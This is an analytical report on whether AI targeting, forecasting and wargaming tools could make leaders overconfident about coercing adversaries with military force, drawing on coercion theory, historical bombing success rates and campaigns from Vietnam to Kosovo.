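# Will AI targeting and decision support increase overconfidence in military coercion?

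## Coercion, overconfidence and the AI tools in question

Military coercion is the use of threats or limited force to make an adversary choose to do what it would otherwise refuse. Governments have tried it with armies and blockades, and for the past century with bombing. Air forces have tended to expect more from bombing than it delivered. In *Bombing to Win*, a study of more than thirty air campaigns, Pape (1996) concluded that bombing can force concessions, but that doing so takes more than its enthusiasts hope. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to find targets, sort intelligence and test plans, and some analysts fear that these tools will make leaders overconfident that force will make an adversary yield.

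An essay in The Insider suggests that perhaps the greatest danger of an emerging technology is that states come to believe it has given them an advantage. It also says that AI may make war more discriminate and reduce the influence of fear and fatigue on decisions. Even tools that are very good at finding targets could therefore make leaders overconfident, if they mistake that success for progress in changing an adversary's mind.

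### Coercion and its forms

In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling described the difference between brute force and coercion as the difference between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor was close to pure brute force. According to Mueller's *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, Israel wanted the reactor gone and presumably did not expect the raid to persuade Iraq to stop wanting nuclear weapons.

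Coercion is more demanding than brute force because it needs the adversary's cooperation. The attacker has to know what the adversary values and fears. The adversary has to understand which behaviour will bring on violence and which will end it, and has to believe that it will be spared if it gives in. Schelling pointed out that a victim facing certain death has no choice to make.

Soldiers and scholars both blur the line between coercion and brute force. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, criticised a draft of US joint doctrine for applying one of Schelling's terms for coercion to what he had called brute force. An officer trained on that vocabulary could easily mistake destroying a target for coercing an adversary. Mendes (2019), in *Air Power Meets Clausewitz*, questions the premise that coercion differs fundamentally from war. Mueller takes a middle position,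 arguing that destruction and coercion lie on a spectrum and that most wars are coercive to some degree, because states usually want the enemy to give up while it can still fight. That seems right, and analysts can still ask of any strike whether its success depends on a decision by the other side.

The draft doctrine used the term "compellence", which Schelling coined in *The Art of Commitment* for threats that make an adversary change what it is doing. Deterrence stops an adversary from starting something. A government that deters can set up its threat and wait, while one that compels has to move first and often has to keep hurting the adversary until it acts. Compellence also needs a deadline and a statement of how far the adversary must go, since "go back" is vaguer than "stop where you are". Assurances are harder too, because a state that demands a one-mile retreat cannot easily prove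 that it will not then demand a second mile.

Timing is a separate problem for coercion. One of Schelling's examples is a six-week bombing campaign that is supposed to stop once guerrillas have kept quiet for six months. Faster targeting would speed up the bombing but would not shorten the six months. Mueller judges compellence harder than deterrence, other things being equal, partly because policies have inertia, though he treats the two as ends of a continuum. An effort to halt an invasion already under way involves both.

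Strategists sort coercive bombing by how it is meant to affect the adversary. Punishment hurts the adversary's people or economy until the harm outweighs what is at stake. The 1986 US raid on Libya was a small example, which did little damage to Libya's capabilities and was meant to influence its decisions. Denial shows the adversary that its military strategy can no longer succeed. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Pape gives the US Linebacker campaigns of 1972 as an example. North Vietnam had switched from guerrilla war to a conventional invasion, which air power and South Vietnamese troops could stop, and Hanoi came to the negotiating table. Decapitation kills or cuts off leaders in the hope that the state yields, stops functioning or changes government. The United States tried it in Afghanistan in October 2001, when a month of strikes on the Taliban's senior command sites failed to kill Mullah Omar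 or the other top leaders.

These are rough categories. Scholars found Pape's version of them, which includes a fourth called risk, too mechanistic, according to an article in War on the Rocks, and a single raid often punishes and denies at once. They do pick out different quantities in the adversary's decision, though, and Mueller writes that decision as an inequality. Let B stand for benefits, C for costs, and p for the chance that resistance succeeds. The adversary complies when

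B(comply) − C(comply) > p × [B(success) − C(success)] + (1 − p) × [B(failure) − C(failure)]

where "success" and "failure" are the two ways that resisting can turn out. Punishment raises the costs of resisting and denial lowers p.

Suppose, as an invented example, that holding a province is worth 100 to a government, that bombing does it 30 in harm whether or not it keeps the province, and that it loses 10 by giving in. Resisting is then worth 100p − 30, where p is its chance of keeping the province, and complying is worth −10. At even odds, resisting is worth 20, so the government fights. To make it give in, denial has to push p below 0.2. Punishment alone, with the odds still even, has to raise the harm from bombing above 60, double the original 30.

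Mueller warns that deaths, nationalist rhetoric and leaders' reputations tend to make the issue in dispute seem more important as a conflict goes on. If the war doubles the value of the province to 200, denial has to bring p below 0.1. Every term in the inequality is the adversary's own estimate, which may be wrong, and a satellite image of a wrecked building doesn't measure any of them.

### From a hit to a concession

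Mueller, following Pape, argues that strategists should decide why to attack before they decide what to attack, because targets matter only through the chain of events that attacking them sets off. In its simplest form, the chain has four links: the weapon hits the target, the hit disables something, the loss affects something the leadership values, and the leadership concedes rather than enduring or retaliating.

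The table gives each link a probability and multiplies them. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented case | Target hit | Something disabled | Loss matters | Leadership concedes | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older aim | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | about 0.09 |
| Better aim | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | about 0.12 |
| Perfect aim | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | about 0.13 |
| Older aim, easier demand | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | about 0.16 |

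Raising the hit rate from 0.70 to 0.95 is a big technical achievement and increases the chance of successful coercion by about a third, but the attempt still fails about 88 times in 100. Adding the same 25 percentage points to the chance of concession, for example by demanding less, increases the chance of success more than a perfect hit rate would.

The value of greater accuracy depends on whether inaccuracy was the main obstacle. Pape argues that precision weapons transformed attacks on tanks, command posts and bridges, which thousands of unguided bombs used to miss. They added little coercive effect against political and economic targets, because air forces could already destroy those with large numbers of unguided bombs. He complains that advocates of strategic bombing nevertheless tend to treat coercive success as a function of bombing technology and to expect the same campaign to work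 on very different enemies.

The later links fail for reasons that have little to do with weapons. Mueller observes that air theorists have often treated enemy societies as fragile mechanisms, although economies and morale are both fairly resilient. Damage that terrifies one group can leave another unmoved. In Schelling's example, the German bombs of 1940 were pure violence to Londoners, but to Churchill's government they were a source of inefficiency that made people late for work. Leaders who expect to lose their power or their lives if they concede may hold out no matter how pointless resistance becomes.

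The four links are not independent. Multiplying the figures still works if each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened, but better aim can change the later figures. Weeks of accurate strikes may raise the chance of concession by persuading an army that it cannot win. They may also lower it by hardening the leadership or killing the people with the authority to concede. If better aim also reduced the last figure from 0.30 to 0.20, the product would be about 0.08, slightly lower than with the older aim. A real campaign also consists of many strikes whose effects accumulate, so a single row of probabilities can only show where the uncertainty lies.

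### What counts as overconfidence

People are overconfident when their judgments are right less often than the probabilities they assign to them imply. One outcome rarely shows whether someone is overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, imagines a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 per cent and loses. The general may have judged badly or had bad luck. A better test is to collect all the battles that generals gave a 70 per cent chance of winning and see whether they won about 70 per cent of them. Calibration is this match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

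Friedman measured overconfidence in nearly 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. These were quick survey answers, so they reflect intuition more than analysis prepared with staff, but they suggest that officials are too certain even before they use AI.

The usual single measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Friedman's officials averaged 0.28, so the typical participant would have done better by answering 0.5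 to every question.

A Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who gives every coercive campaign the same chance of success, equal to the historical average, is well calibrated over the long run but no help in choosing between campaigns. An AI tool could improve leaders' Brier scores by separating promising cases from hopeless ones while leaving them overconfident about the promising ones. Tests for overconfidence therefore need to measure calibration separately.

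Psychologists use "overconfidence" more broadly. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy found three meanings in the research: overestimating one's own performance or chance of success, wrongly ranking oneself above others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. They also showed that the most common type of experiment, which asks people how likely they are to have a particular answer right, cannot separate overestimation from excess certainty. A leader's estimate that a bombing campaign has a 90 per cent chance of success is ambiguous in the same way. The ambiguity matters little for this report, because either error makes expected success higher than actual success.

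Optimism about capability is different from overconfidence in coercion. A commander who expects 95 per cent of weapons to hit, and sees 95 per cent hit, is well calibrated about weapons. The commander makes an error if that result makes them equally confident about what the adversary will decide.

Taking a gamble is not overconfident if one has stated the odds honestly. In February 1965 McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, recommended sustained bombing of North Vietnam. In *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy’s Memo to President Johnson, February 7, 1965*, Bundy (1965) wrote that the policy might fail and that the odds of success might be "somewhere between 25% and 75%". He thought it worth doing even if it failed, partly because it would answer the charge that Washington had not done all it could. It is hard to call a range that wide overconfident about how Hanoi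 would respond. If Bundy was too sure of anything, it was that the bombing would be worthwhile even if it failed.

A leader's public promise of quick victory is poor evidence of how likely the leader privately thinks victory is. Bundy's *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, the covering paper for the same proposal, concedes that American officials had too often given the impression of expecting an early solution when those living with the war knew that none was possible. Mueller notes that many hopeless coercive efforts serve domestic or international political purposes and that nobody behind them expects them to work.

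### The AI tools and the exact question

Most of the AI tools in question are decision-support systems, which gather information, rank options or recommend actions while a person formally decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the military versions as software that takes in many kinds of data, produces information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, gives users a shared picture of the situation and connects to existing systems. Three uses of these systems bear on coercion.

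Among the AI tools in question, those for targeting are the most visible. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war on Iran and used AI to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages. Such tools affect the chance of a hit and perhaps the choice of what to disable.

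Forecasting an adversary's behaviour is relevant to the later links. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a system that flags unusual adversary behaviour for a senior commander, assesses the risks and suggests ways to deter the adversary. A good forecasting tool would often predict that a threat is unlikely to work, so there is no reason to assume that it raises a commander's confidence.

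The last use is wargaming and planning advice. In January 2026 the US Department of War announced one project to develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it) and another to speed up AI-enabled simulation. In a simulation, a player, a rule or a model determines whether the imagined adversary concedes or fights on, and planners can form a belief about the real adversary based only on that outcome.

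Armed forces can check a targeting tool's output far more easily than a forecast of whether an enemy will surrender, and this difference may matter more than any defect in the software. David Omand, a former head of British signals intelligence, warned of institutions becoming better at counting human behaviour than at explaining it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites his warning in a discussion of targeting that goes back to airpower enthusiasts of the 1920s, who hoped to defeat a future enemy by systematically bombing its industry.

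Evidence could show whether AI widens the gap between expected and actual success, compared with the same decision made without AI. Asking only whether AI makes leaders more confident is too loose, because more confidence may be justified. In the invented figures used earlier, better aim raises the true chance of success from 0.09 to 0.12. If a leader's estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the gap grows from 0.11 to 0.28, and AI has made the overconfidence worse. If the estimate rises only from 0.20 to 0.22, the gap shrinks to 0.10, so the leader is more confident than before but slightly less overconfident.

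This is hard to measure directly. Wars are few, officials seldom state probabilities, and governments classify the judgments that matter most, as Friedman points out. Researchers must also define success in advance. Mueller counts coercion as successful only when the adversary complies and would not have done so otherwise, but adversaries often comply only in part. Schelling notes that governments are tempted to change their aims during a coercive campaign, which would make earlier forecasts nearly impossible to score. Selection could also distort the success rate, because if AI makes strikes look easy, leaders may try to coerce tougher adversaries than before. The rate could then fall even though the tools improved every attempt.

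Researchers cannot observe the same war both with and without AI tools, but they can give officials the same hypothetical crisis, show AI advice to a random half of them, and compare how likely each group thinks the adversary is to concede. This would measure how much the advice changes officials' expectations, but not how often adversaries actually concede. The best available guide to that is the record of past campaigns.

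## How often bombing has forced concessions

Over the past century, about a third to two fifths of attempts to coerce an adversary with air power have succeeded. A leader who gives a new campaign a 90 per cent chance of success therefore needs a good reason to think it is unlike the others. The success rate alone does not show that leaders have been overconfident, because that also depends on what they expected. Historians know much more about how campaigns ended than about the odds officials gave them beforehand.

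### The counts

Pape tried to list every coercive campaign of strategic bombing between 1917 and 1991. He found 33, of which 14 succeeded and 19 failed. He counted a campaign as a success if the target met the attacker's demands before its final defeat. He included a case only if the attacker demanded something important and the target understood the threat and was able to resist. He left out, for example, Britain's 1934 bombing of Quteibi tribesmen in Aden, which was meant to make them pay a $500 fine and surrender some caravan raiders.

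Pape split campaigns that changed character partway through, which produced 40 cases. He then rated each target's civilian and military vulnerability. Civilian vulnerability was high if at least 1 per cent of the population might die despite the best precautions. Military vulnerability was high if the target could no longer be sure of taking or holding the disputed territory, even with extra effort. The table shows how many attempts succeeded in each group.

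| | High military vulnerability | Lower military vulnerability | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High civilian vulnerability | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 16 |
| Lower civilian vulnerability | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 24 |
| All cases | 14 of 17 | 2 of 23 | 16 of 40 |

Coercion succeeded in 82 per cent of cases against militarily vulnerable targets and 9 per cent of cases against other targets. Civilian vulnerability made much less difference. All four cases involving nuclear threats succeeded. Without them, the success rate is 33 per cent whether or not civilians were highly vulnerable. The gap by military vulnerability widens, with coercion succeeding in 12 of 15 cases against militarily vulnerable targets and in none of the 21 others.

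Pape's explanation is that conventional bombs do little damage compared with what modern states will bear for territory they care about. A government that still expects to win will accept the losses. Once it expects to lose, it gains nothing by accepting them, so it has a reason to stop, though it may still hold out. In all three cases that Pape's theory failed to predict, the target held out despite a bad military position: the Spanish Republic in 1939, Britain and France over Poland in the same year, and Germany in 1945.

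The pattern is strong, but military vulnerability as Pape defines it is close to the outcome he wants to explain. A historian who knows that a government gave in may be inclined to judge its military position hopeless. The successes also include cases in which bombing contributed little. Britain and France gave way over Czechoslovakia in 1938 without being bombed, and German armies were overrunning Poland in 1939 and the Netherlands in 1940. Pape acknowledges that other instruments contributed in many of the cases, so his success rate probably overstates how often bombing forced concessions.

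Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, extended the period to 1999 and used probit analysis, a statistical method that estimates how each factor changes the probability of success while holding the others constant. Success was more likely when the target's military was more vulnerable and less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership. Civilian vulnerability had no effect, nor did whether the target was a democracy or a dictatorship. Reason's *Why Bombing Syria Isn't Likely to Work* quotes their overall count of 19 successes in 53 attempts, or 36 per cent. The two lists of cases must overlap heavily, so the agreement with Pape offers some reassurance about his coding but does not test his findings on new wars.

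Researchers disagree somewhat about whether punishment helps. *The U.S. just bombed 3 sites in Syria*, an article by political scientists in Good Authority, reports that air strategies are more likely to succeed when they combine denial with punishment of the public and the regime. Punishment may help a campaign that is already defeating the adversary's army, even if it achieves little on its own.

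*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) counts threats rather than bombing campaigns. It covers 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened force if it refused. Targets complied fully in 87 of them, or 41 per cent. The dataset excludes threats between states already at war, so this figure measures how often targets gave in to peacetime threats of force, whether by land, sea or air.

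Stronger states did worse in these episodes. Challengers that outspent their targets on defence won full compliance 36 per cent of the time, while those that spent less won it 60 per cent of the time. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded in 18 per cent of their threats against states without them, compared with 46 per cent in all other episodes. Sechser suggests that targets have more reason to stand firm against a powerful challenger because more of their reputation is at stake. Powerful states may also demand more. These simple comparisons do not control for the size of the demand, but they give reason not to assume that a military advantage will produce concessions.

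The lowest success rate comes from the smallest sample. The U.S. Institute of Peace's *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy*, edited by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, covers eight American attempts after the Cold War to change an adversary's behaviour by threats or limited force. According to the Institute, Art said such attempts had met their objective only 20 per cent of the time. Twenty per cent of eight isn't a whole number, so Art presumably divided some episodes or counted them differently. He also said that objectives often changed along the way and that success was hard to define. With so few cases, one or two different judgments would change the rate substantially.

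### Threats that needed no bombs

Whether a case counts as a success can depend on how coercion is defined. Pape counts the 1991 Gulf War as a success because air attacks made Iraq give up Kuwait while Iraq still had an army. Sechser counts it as a failure because Iraq rejected the American demand of 1990, and the United States and its allies then got what they wanted by force. Both definitions are reasonable, but Pape's is more useful for comparing ways of bombing, and Sechser's for estimating whether a threat will avoid a war.

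Selection is a harder problem. The most successful threats never lead to bombing, so a list of bombing campaigns mostly covers targets that had already refused to concede. Suppose an attacker threatens 100 governments with bombing. Fifty concede at once, and the attacker bombs the other 50, of which 15 then concede. Bombing succeeded in 30 per cent of the cases where it was used, but coercion as a whole succeeded in 65 per cent.

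Horowitz and Reiter deal with part of this problem by counting a threat as a success if the target complied without an attack. They could not count governments that gave in before anyone made an explicit threat. A state with obviously superior bombers may win its easy disputes this way and end up in crises only with its most stubborn opponents, which could explain some of Sechser's results about strong challengers. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, reason similarly about nuclear weapons. They expect a capability to affect the outcome of a crisis when the parties had not already taken it into account in the decision that began the crisis. In their data, nuclear compellence succeeds about 30 per cent of the time.

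Selection can also raise recorded success rates. Governments seldom make threats they consider hopeless, so the lists leave out some likely failures. Nobody knows how large these opposing effects are.

The right figure depends on the decision. In the invented example, a leader who is deciding whether to make a threat, and is willing to bomb if the target refuses, should expect to succeed 65 per cent of the time. Once the target has refused, the chance of success falls to 30 per cent. A leader who still relies on the first figure after the threat has failed will be overconfident when the bombing starts.

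### Expectations and results in four campaigns

Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, is the best-known failure. It was meant to make Hanoi stop supporting the insurgency in South Vietnam, but it did not. Pape attributes this to North Vietnam's guerrilla strategy, since guerrillas need few supplies and offer bombers few useful targets. But it is not clear that the officials who proposed the campaign were overconfident, because McGeorge Bundy's memo gave a wide range of odds.

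The Linebacker campaigns of 1972 did better, although North Vietnam was just as determined, its civilians were less exposed and the Americans attacked nearly the same military targets. Pape credits Hanoi's switch to a conventional invasion, which is probably the most important difference. But the Americans also had laser-guided bombs in useful numbers by 1972, and they were demanding less, since they no longer insisted that North Vietnamese troops leave the South.

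In the 1991 war against Iraq, some American planners hoped that strikes on leaders, communications, electricity and oil would overthrow Saddam Hussein or paralyse his government. The US Air Force's official *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) concluded that the attacks on leadership and communications fell short of those hopes. Saddam stayed in power and could still communicate with his army. Bombing shut down most of Iraq's electricity supply early in the war, but Iraq did not leave Kuwait for weeks. Pape argues that advocates of bombing the power plants prevailed partly because the American defence community had forgotten that similar attacks failed in Korea and Vietnam.

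Attacks on the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait achieved far more than the strikes on Baghdad. By Pape's estimate, six weeks of bombing killed more than 30,000 soldiers, led another 100,000 to desert and destroyed 2,500 pieces of heavy equipment behind the front. Iraq could not move its reserves to fill the gaps. Anyone who looked only at the quick victory could easily have credited the strikes on Baghdad with results that came mostly from the strikes on the army. According to Pape, many advocates of strategic bombing drew roughly that lesson, and in the 1990s they argued that a few precise strikes on leaders would let the United States coerce almost any opponent.

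Bosnia in 1995 is the clearest success of the four. NATO aircraft bombed Bosnian Serb command posts, military units and supply bridges while about 100,000 Croat and Bosnian Muslim troops attacked a Bosnian Serb army half that size. The Serbian leadership came to the talks at Dayton that settled the war, although NATO had not bombed Belgrade. Pape argues that the bombing mattered because it stopped the Bosnian Serbs from massing against the ground offensive. Because the bombing and the offensive happened together, it is impossible to tell how much bombing would have achieved alone, or whether it would have been enough.

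The gap between plan and result was widest over Kosovo in 1999. By Pape's account, NATO planned three days of strikes against 51 targets. The bombing lasted 78 days before the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic agreed to give up control of the province. According to The National Interest's *Sky High*, there were great hopes for precision weapons and information warfare, but Pentagon planners and State Department spokesmen admitted at the start that they did not expect air power alone to make Milosevic concede. The three-day plan suggests that some of NATO's nineteen governments expected a quick concession, but it does not show how likely they thought one was, and it may have been all that the governments could agree on.

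Why Milosevic conceded is still disputed. The military historian John Keegan, long a sceptic about air power, decided that the capitulation of 3 June had "proved that a war can be won by airpower alone", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower and Its Critics*. Byman and Waxman argue in *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate* that bombing instead worked in combination with the threat of a ground invasion, the Kosovo Liberation Army (the Albanian guerrilla force fighting Serbian troops) and Russia's declining support for Serbia.

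Pape gives most weight to the threat of invasion. NATO put more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders, widened supply roads in Albania and called up tens of thousands of reserves. Pape also points out that the bombing killed about 500 Serb civilians, a modest number by historical standards, and that attacks on new strategic targets were falling off sharply near the end. NATO's visible preparations are better evidence for his view than his quotation from the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, who said on 8 June that NATO had a plan for a ground operation if the peace deal was not carried out. Chernomyrdin said this five days after the capitulation that Keegan described, so the warning could have kept Milosevic to the deal but can't explain why he first accepted it.

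In *Bombing to Bargain?*, Allen and Vincent (2011) looked for patterns within the 78 days and found that the intensity of the bombing, its duration and outside mediation were all important predictors of the Serbian government's behaviour. This is evidence that the bombing mattered, but it doesn't show that the bombing would have worked without the other pressures, which were present for much of the same period.

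Byman and Waxman think that asking whether air power alone can coerce is the wrong question, because an adversary responds to all the pressures on it together. That seems right for explaining why a war ended, but the question still matters to a government that has ruled out ground troops and wants to know what bombing can do without them. Kosovo is encouraging for that government only if Milosevic did not fear a ground invasion.

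### Strikes on leaders and governments

Attempts to win quickly by attacking leaders have been especially disappointing. The 2003 invasion of Iraq opened with a three-day effort to "shock and awe" the Iraqi leadership into surrendering without a fight. Pape recounts that it failed and that air power soon shifted to the Republican Guard and other units defending the approaches to Baghdad. Iraqi soldiers were exposed to air attack if they massed and easy for ground troops to defeat if they scattered, and most abandoned their positions. The United States overthrew the government within about six weeks, but it did so by conquering the country rather than by coercing its leaders.

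Pape goes further, claiming that air power alone has never toppled a government. The obvious counterexamples are weak. Milosevic lost Kosovo in 1999 but stayed in office until after an election the following year. The Taliban government fell in 2001 when Afghan ground forces attacked with American air support, after a month of strikes on its leaders had failed. Reason calls NATO air power crucial to Muammar Gaddafi's overthrow in Libya in 2011, but rebels were fighting on the ground, and the bombing gave them time to get weapons and learn to use them. Italy in 1943 is perhaps the closest case. Its new government surrendered when the Allies held only a tiny part of the mainland, but Allied armies had already taken Sicily.

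Threats have occasionally removed a regime without any bombing. Sechser, for example, counts the American removal of the Trujillo regime in the Dominican Republic in 1961 as a successful threat. Outside military pressure can therefore bring down a government without a ground war, although bombing alone has not yet done so.

Pape's claim appears to be true, but it has had few real tests. The leadership strikes of 1991, 2001 and 2003 were serious attempts to bring down or paralyse a government from the air. If each had had an independent 63 per cent chance of success, all three would still have failed about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so three failures do not rule out even fairly good odds. One attempt lasted only three days and another a month, so these two provide little evidence about longer campaigns.

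Horowitz and Reiter's finding about demands for a change of leadership is a better reason for doubt because it rests on a much larger set of cases. It justifies giving any new attempt a low chance of success, but not zero.

### What precision changed

The Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam shows how much guided weapons improved bombing. Benitez and Pietrucha (2016), in *Political Airpower, Part II*, report that it survived 871 sorties during Rolling Thunder and that 11 American aircraft were lost in those attacks. In May 1972 a dozen aircraft with laser-guided bombs brought it down in one morning. These bombs were ten times as likely as unguided ones to hit a small target directly.

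Bombing became more accurate in later wars. Guided weapons made up 8 per cent of the munitions used against Iraq in 1991 but produced an estimated 75 per cent of the effects. However, crews had to cancel one in three laser-guided attacks in that war because of cloud, sandstorms or smoke. By 1999 B-2 bombers were dropping satellite-guided bombs that did not need a clear view, and the share of American strike aircraft able to use guided weapons had risen from 10 to 90 per cent.

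Greater accuracy also protected aircrews, who could hit targets from higher up and return less often. NATO told its crews over Kosovo not to fly below 15,000 feet. Civilian harm fell too, and Benitez and Pietrucha write that guided weapons cut unintended casualties to levels nobody would have imagined a few decades earlier. But a 2,000-pound bomb that lands exactly on target can still throw fragments thousands of feet, and the two officers complain that politicians came to expect more control over violence than the weapons could provide.

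Bombing can do more harm overall even when each bomb does less. A country that halves the civilian deaths per bomb but drops three times as many bombs kills one and a half times as many civilians. Benitez and Pietrucha think precision made force easier to choose, and describe precision strikes as a default policy option for the United States after 1991.

None of these improvements helps an attacker predict what the adversary will do after losing the bridge. Pape's view that precision adds coercive power mainly against armies fits the four campaigns reasonably well, but the evidence is thin. Pape's dataset ends in 1991 and Horowitz and Reiter's in 1999, so their success rates mostly describe bombing with unguided weapons. Those rates alone cannot disprove the claim that precision has transformed coercion.

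Precision may even make a threat less convincing. In *Flying to Fail*, Post (2019) examined 210 cases of compellence and found that threats backed by air mobilisations were less likely to succeed than those backed by naval or land mobilisations. Post argues that sending aircraft shows little resolve because it is cheaper, endangers fewer lives, commits leaders less politically, adds little risk of a wider fight and does not shift the balance of forces much. Several of these features also make air power attractive to the government using it.

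Sending aircraft may still be better than making no show of force, since Sechser found that threats succeeded 50 per cent of the time with some demonstration of force and 12.5 per cent of the time without one. Good Authority reports that states are more likely to choose airstrikes when they have little at stake, so an adversary that treats air power as a sign of weak resolve may be right. In that case, sending troops would produce a better result only if the government was actually willing to fight harder.

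*Cheap fights, credible threats*, a study of armed drones, argues instead that threats may be more believable from a state that can keep attacking for years with few losses than from one whose public will soon tire of casualties. The 259 foreign military officers surveyed for the study found costly signals less credible than theorists have assumed. The officers were giving opinions, not deciding whether to concede anything, so Post's evidence from actual crises deserves more weight. But drones were not available in most of those crises, and the argument about endurance could be correct for long conflicts.

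### Overestimation and difficulty

The success rates are good evidence that coercion is difficult, but weak evidence that leaders misjudge it. If an attempt has a 36 per cent chance of success, it is worth making whenever the government values the concession at more than about 2.8 times everything it would give up by trying. A government that reasoned this way could fail nearly two thirds of the time without being overconfident.

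Pape also argues that leaders very often overestimate the prospects for coercion and underestimate its costs. He says there are almost no cases in which a government passed up an attempt that would probably have worked. If leaders were too pessimistic as often as too optimistic, there should be many such cases. The argument has some force, but missed opportunities are much harder to find than failed campaigns. When a government wrongly decides against a threat, historians have no bombing to study, and nobody can be sure the threat would have worked.

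Leaders also seem not to have become more cautious as failures accumulated. Dziubinski (2004), in *Compellence*, found that the success of compellence dropped rapidly after the Second World War and stayed low until 2001, while states kept attempting it at the historical rate. If leaders had learned from experience, they might have tried it less often. But they might have continued because the stakes were higher or because force had become cheaper, so their persistence does not prove they were mistaken.

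The direct evidence is what people wrote or planned beforehand. In late 1914 German naval staff hoped that air raids on London would help force England to submit, citing "the well-known nervousness of the public". The raids failed to take Britain out of the war. The hopes for strikes on Baghdad in 1991, the three-day plan for Kosovo and the three days of "shock and awe" in 2003 follow a similar pattern. In each case some planners expected attacks on leaders, morale or a short list of targets to produce a political result much faster than they did, if they did so at all. By contrast, Bundy gave a wide range for Vietnam, and some American officials doubted in 1999 that bombing alone would work. The examples are also famous because they went badly, so a fair test would include forecasts from campaigns that went well, such as Bosnia. It would also need forecasts stated as probabilities, and most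 of these documents contain only hopes.

Some overestimation would appear even if officials had no bias. Suppose that every campaign has a true chance of success of 35 per cent, that half of the staff estimates come out at 20 per cent and half at 50, and that leaders launch a campaign only when its estimate is above 40. The estimates are right on average, but leaders launch only the campaigns estimated at 50 per cent, so they overestimate the chance of success by 15 points in every campaign they launch. Leaders could correct for this by moving each estimate towards the historical success rate, and moving it further when the forecasters have a poor record.

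Governments have therefore probably overestimated coercion in the campaigns they chose to fight, most clearly in how quickly they expected results and in what they expected from strikes on enemy leaders. The evidence is not sufficient to estimate the size of the error, and governments that judged the odds correctly would still have experienced many of the failures.

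## Earlier computer and systems models of bombing

Armed forces calculated the effects of bombing long before modern AI. During the Vietnam War the US Air Force used computers to find trucks on jungle roads. From about 1990 American planners modelled whole enemy states as systems that would stop working if bombs hit the right parts. These are the closest precedents for AI targeting and planning tools, and they described what an enemy depended on much better than they predicted what it would do. The United States bombed North Vietnam even though one series of wargames had predicted the North's response fairly well.

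### Counting trucks in Laos

By 1966 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had decided that Rolling Thunder was failing. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005) recounts that he asked a group of scientists for a cheaper way to press Hanoi into calling off the war. Part of their answer became Igloo White, an electronic network that monitored the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads and paths through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South.

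Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors, most of which picked up sound or ground vibrations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). Other aircraft relayed the signals to a base in Thailand, where two of the most powerful computers then available matched them to maps of the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Analysts worked out each convoy's speed and direction, and strike aircraft sometimes arrived within five minutes. They bombed a whole zone because the sensors could not locate individual trucks.

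The Air Force measured success by the number of trucks it destroyed or damaged. It reported 6,000 for the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 for the next and 20,000 for 1970–71. The last figure was far higher than the US embassy's estimate of the number of trucks in all of North Vietnam. Senate staff wrote in 1971 that most officials discounted the Air Force's claims by about 30 per cent, while the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted them by 75 per cent. Those discounts would reduce the 20,000 trucks claimed for 1970–71 to about 14,000 and 5,000 respectively.

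The sceptics may have been too sceptical. The historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. But Nalty thinks the large orders of 1971 probably reflected preparations for an invasion more than past losses. It is also unclear how much the sensors contributed. The most effective aircraft against trucks were gunships, which found most of their targets themselves. General Alton Slay, who oversaw the Air Force's operations in the theatre, doubted anyone could prove that the sensor-guided night attacks had destroyed a single truck.

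The sensors could monitor only roads that the Americans already knew about, and the trail may eventually have had 12,000 miles of roads and paths. North Vietnamese troops also destroyed sensors or played them recordings of truck noise. In 1971 an Air Force officer told a journalist that the enemy used to have darkness and trees to hide under, but "now he has nothing". The following spring North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, some of which had come down the trail undetected. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, blamed the assumption that the sensors covered the road network adequately.

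Even a perfect count of trucks would have revealed little about whether Hanoi would give in. The Pentagon analyst Thomas Thayer suggested that only about a twentieth of North Vietnam's imports started down the trail and that more than two thirds of that arrived. This was enough, because Hanoi could fight less whenever supplies ran short, and its allies paid to replace what the bombs destroyed. Nalty concludes that the campaign increased the war's burden on North Vietnam without undermining its resolve.

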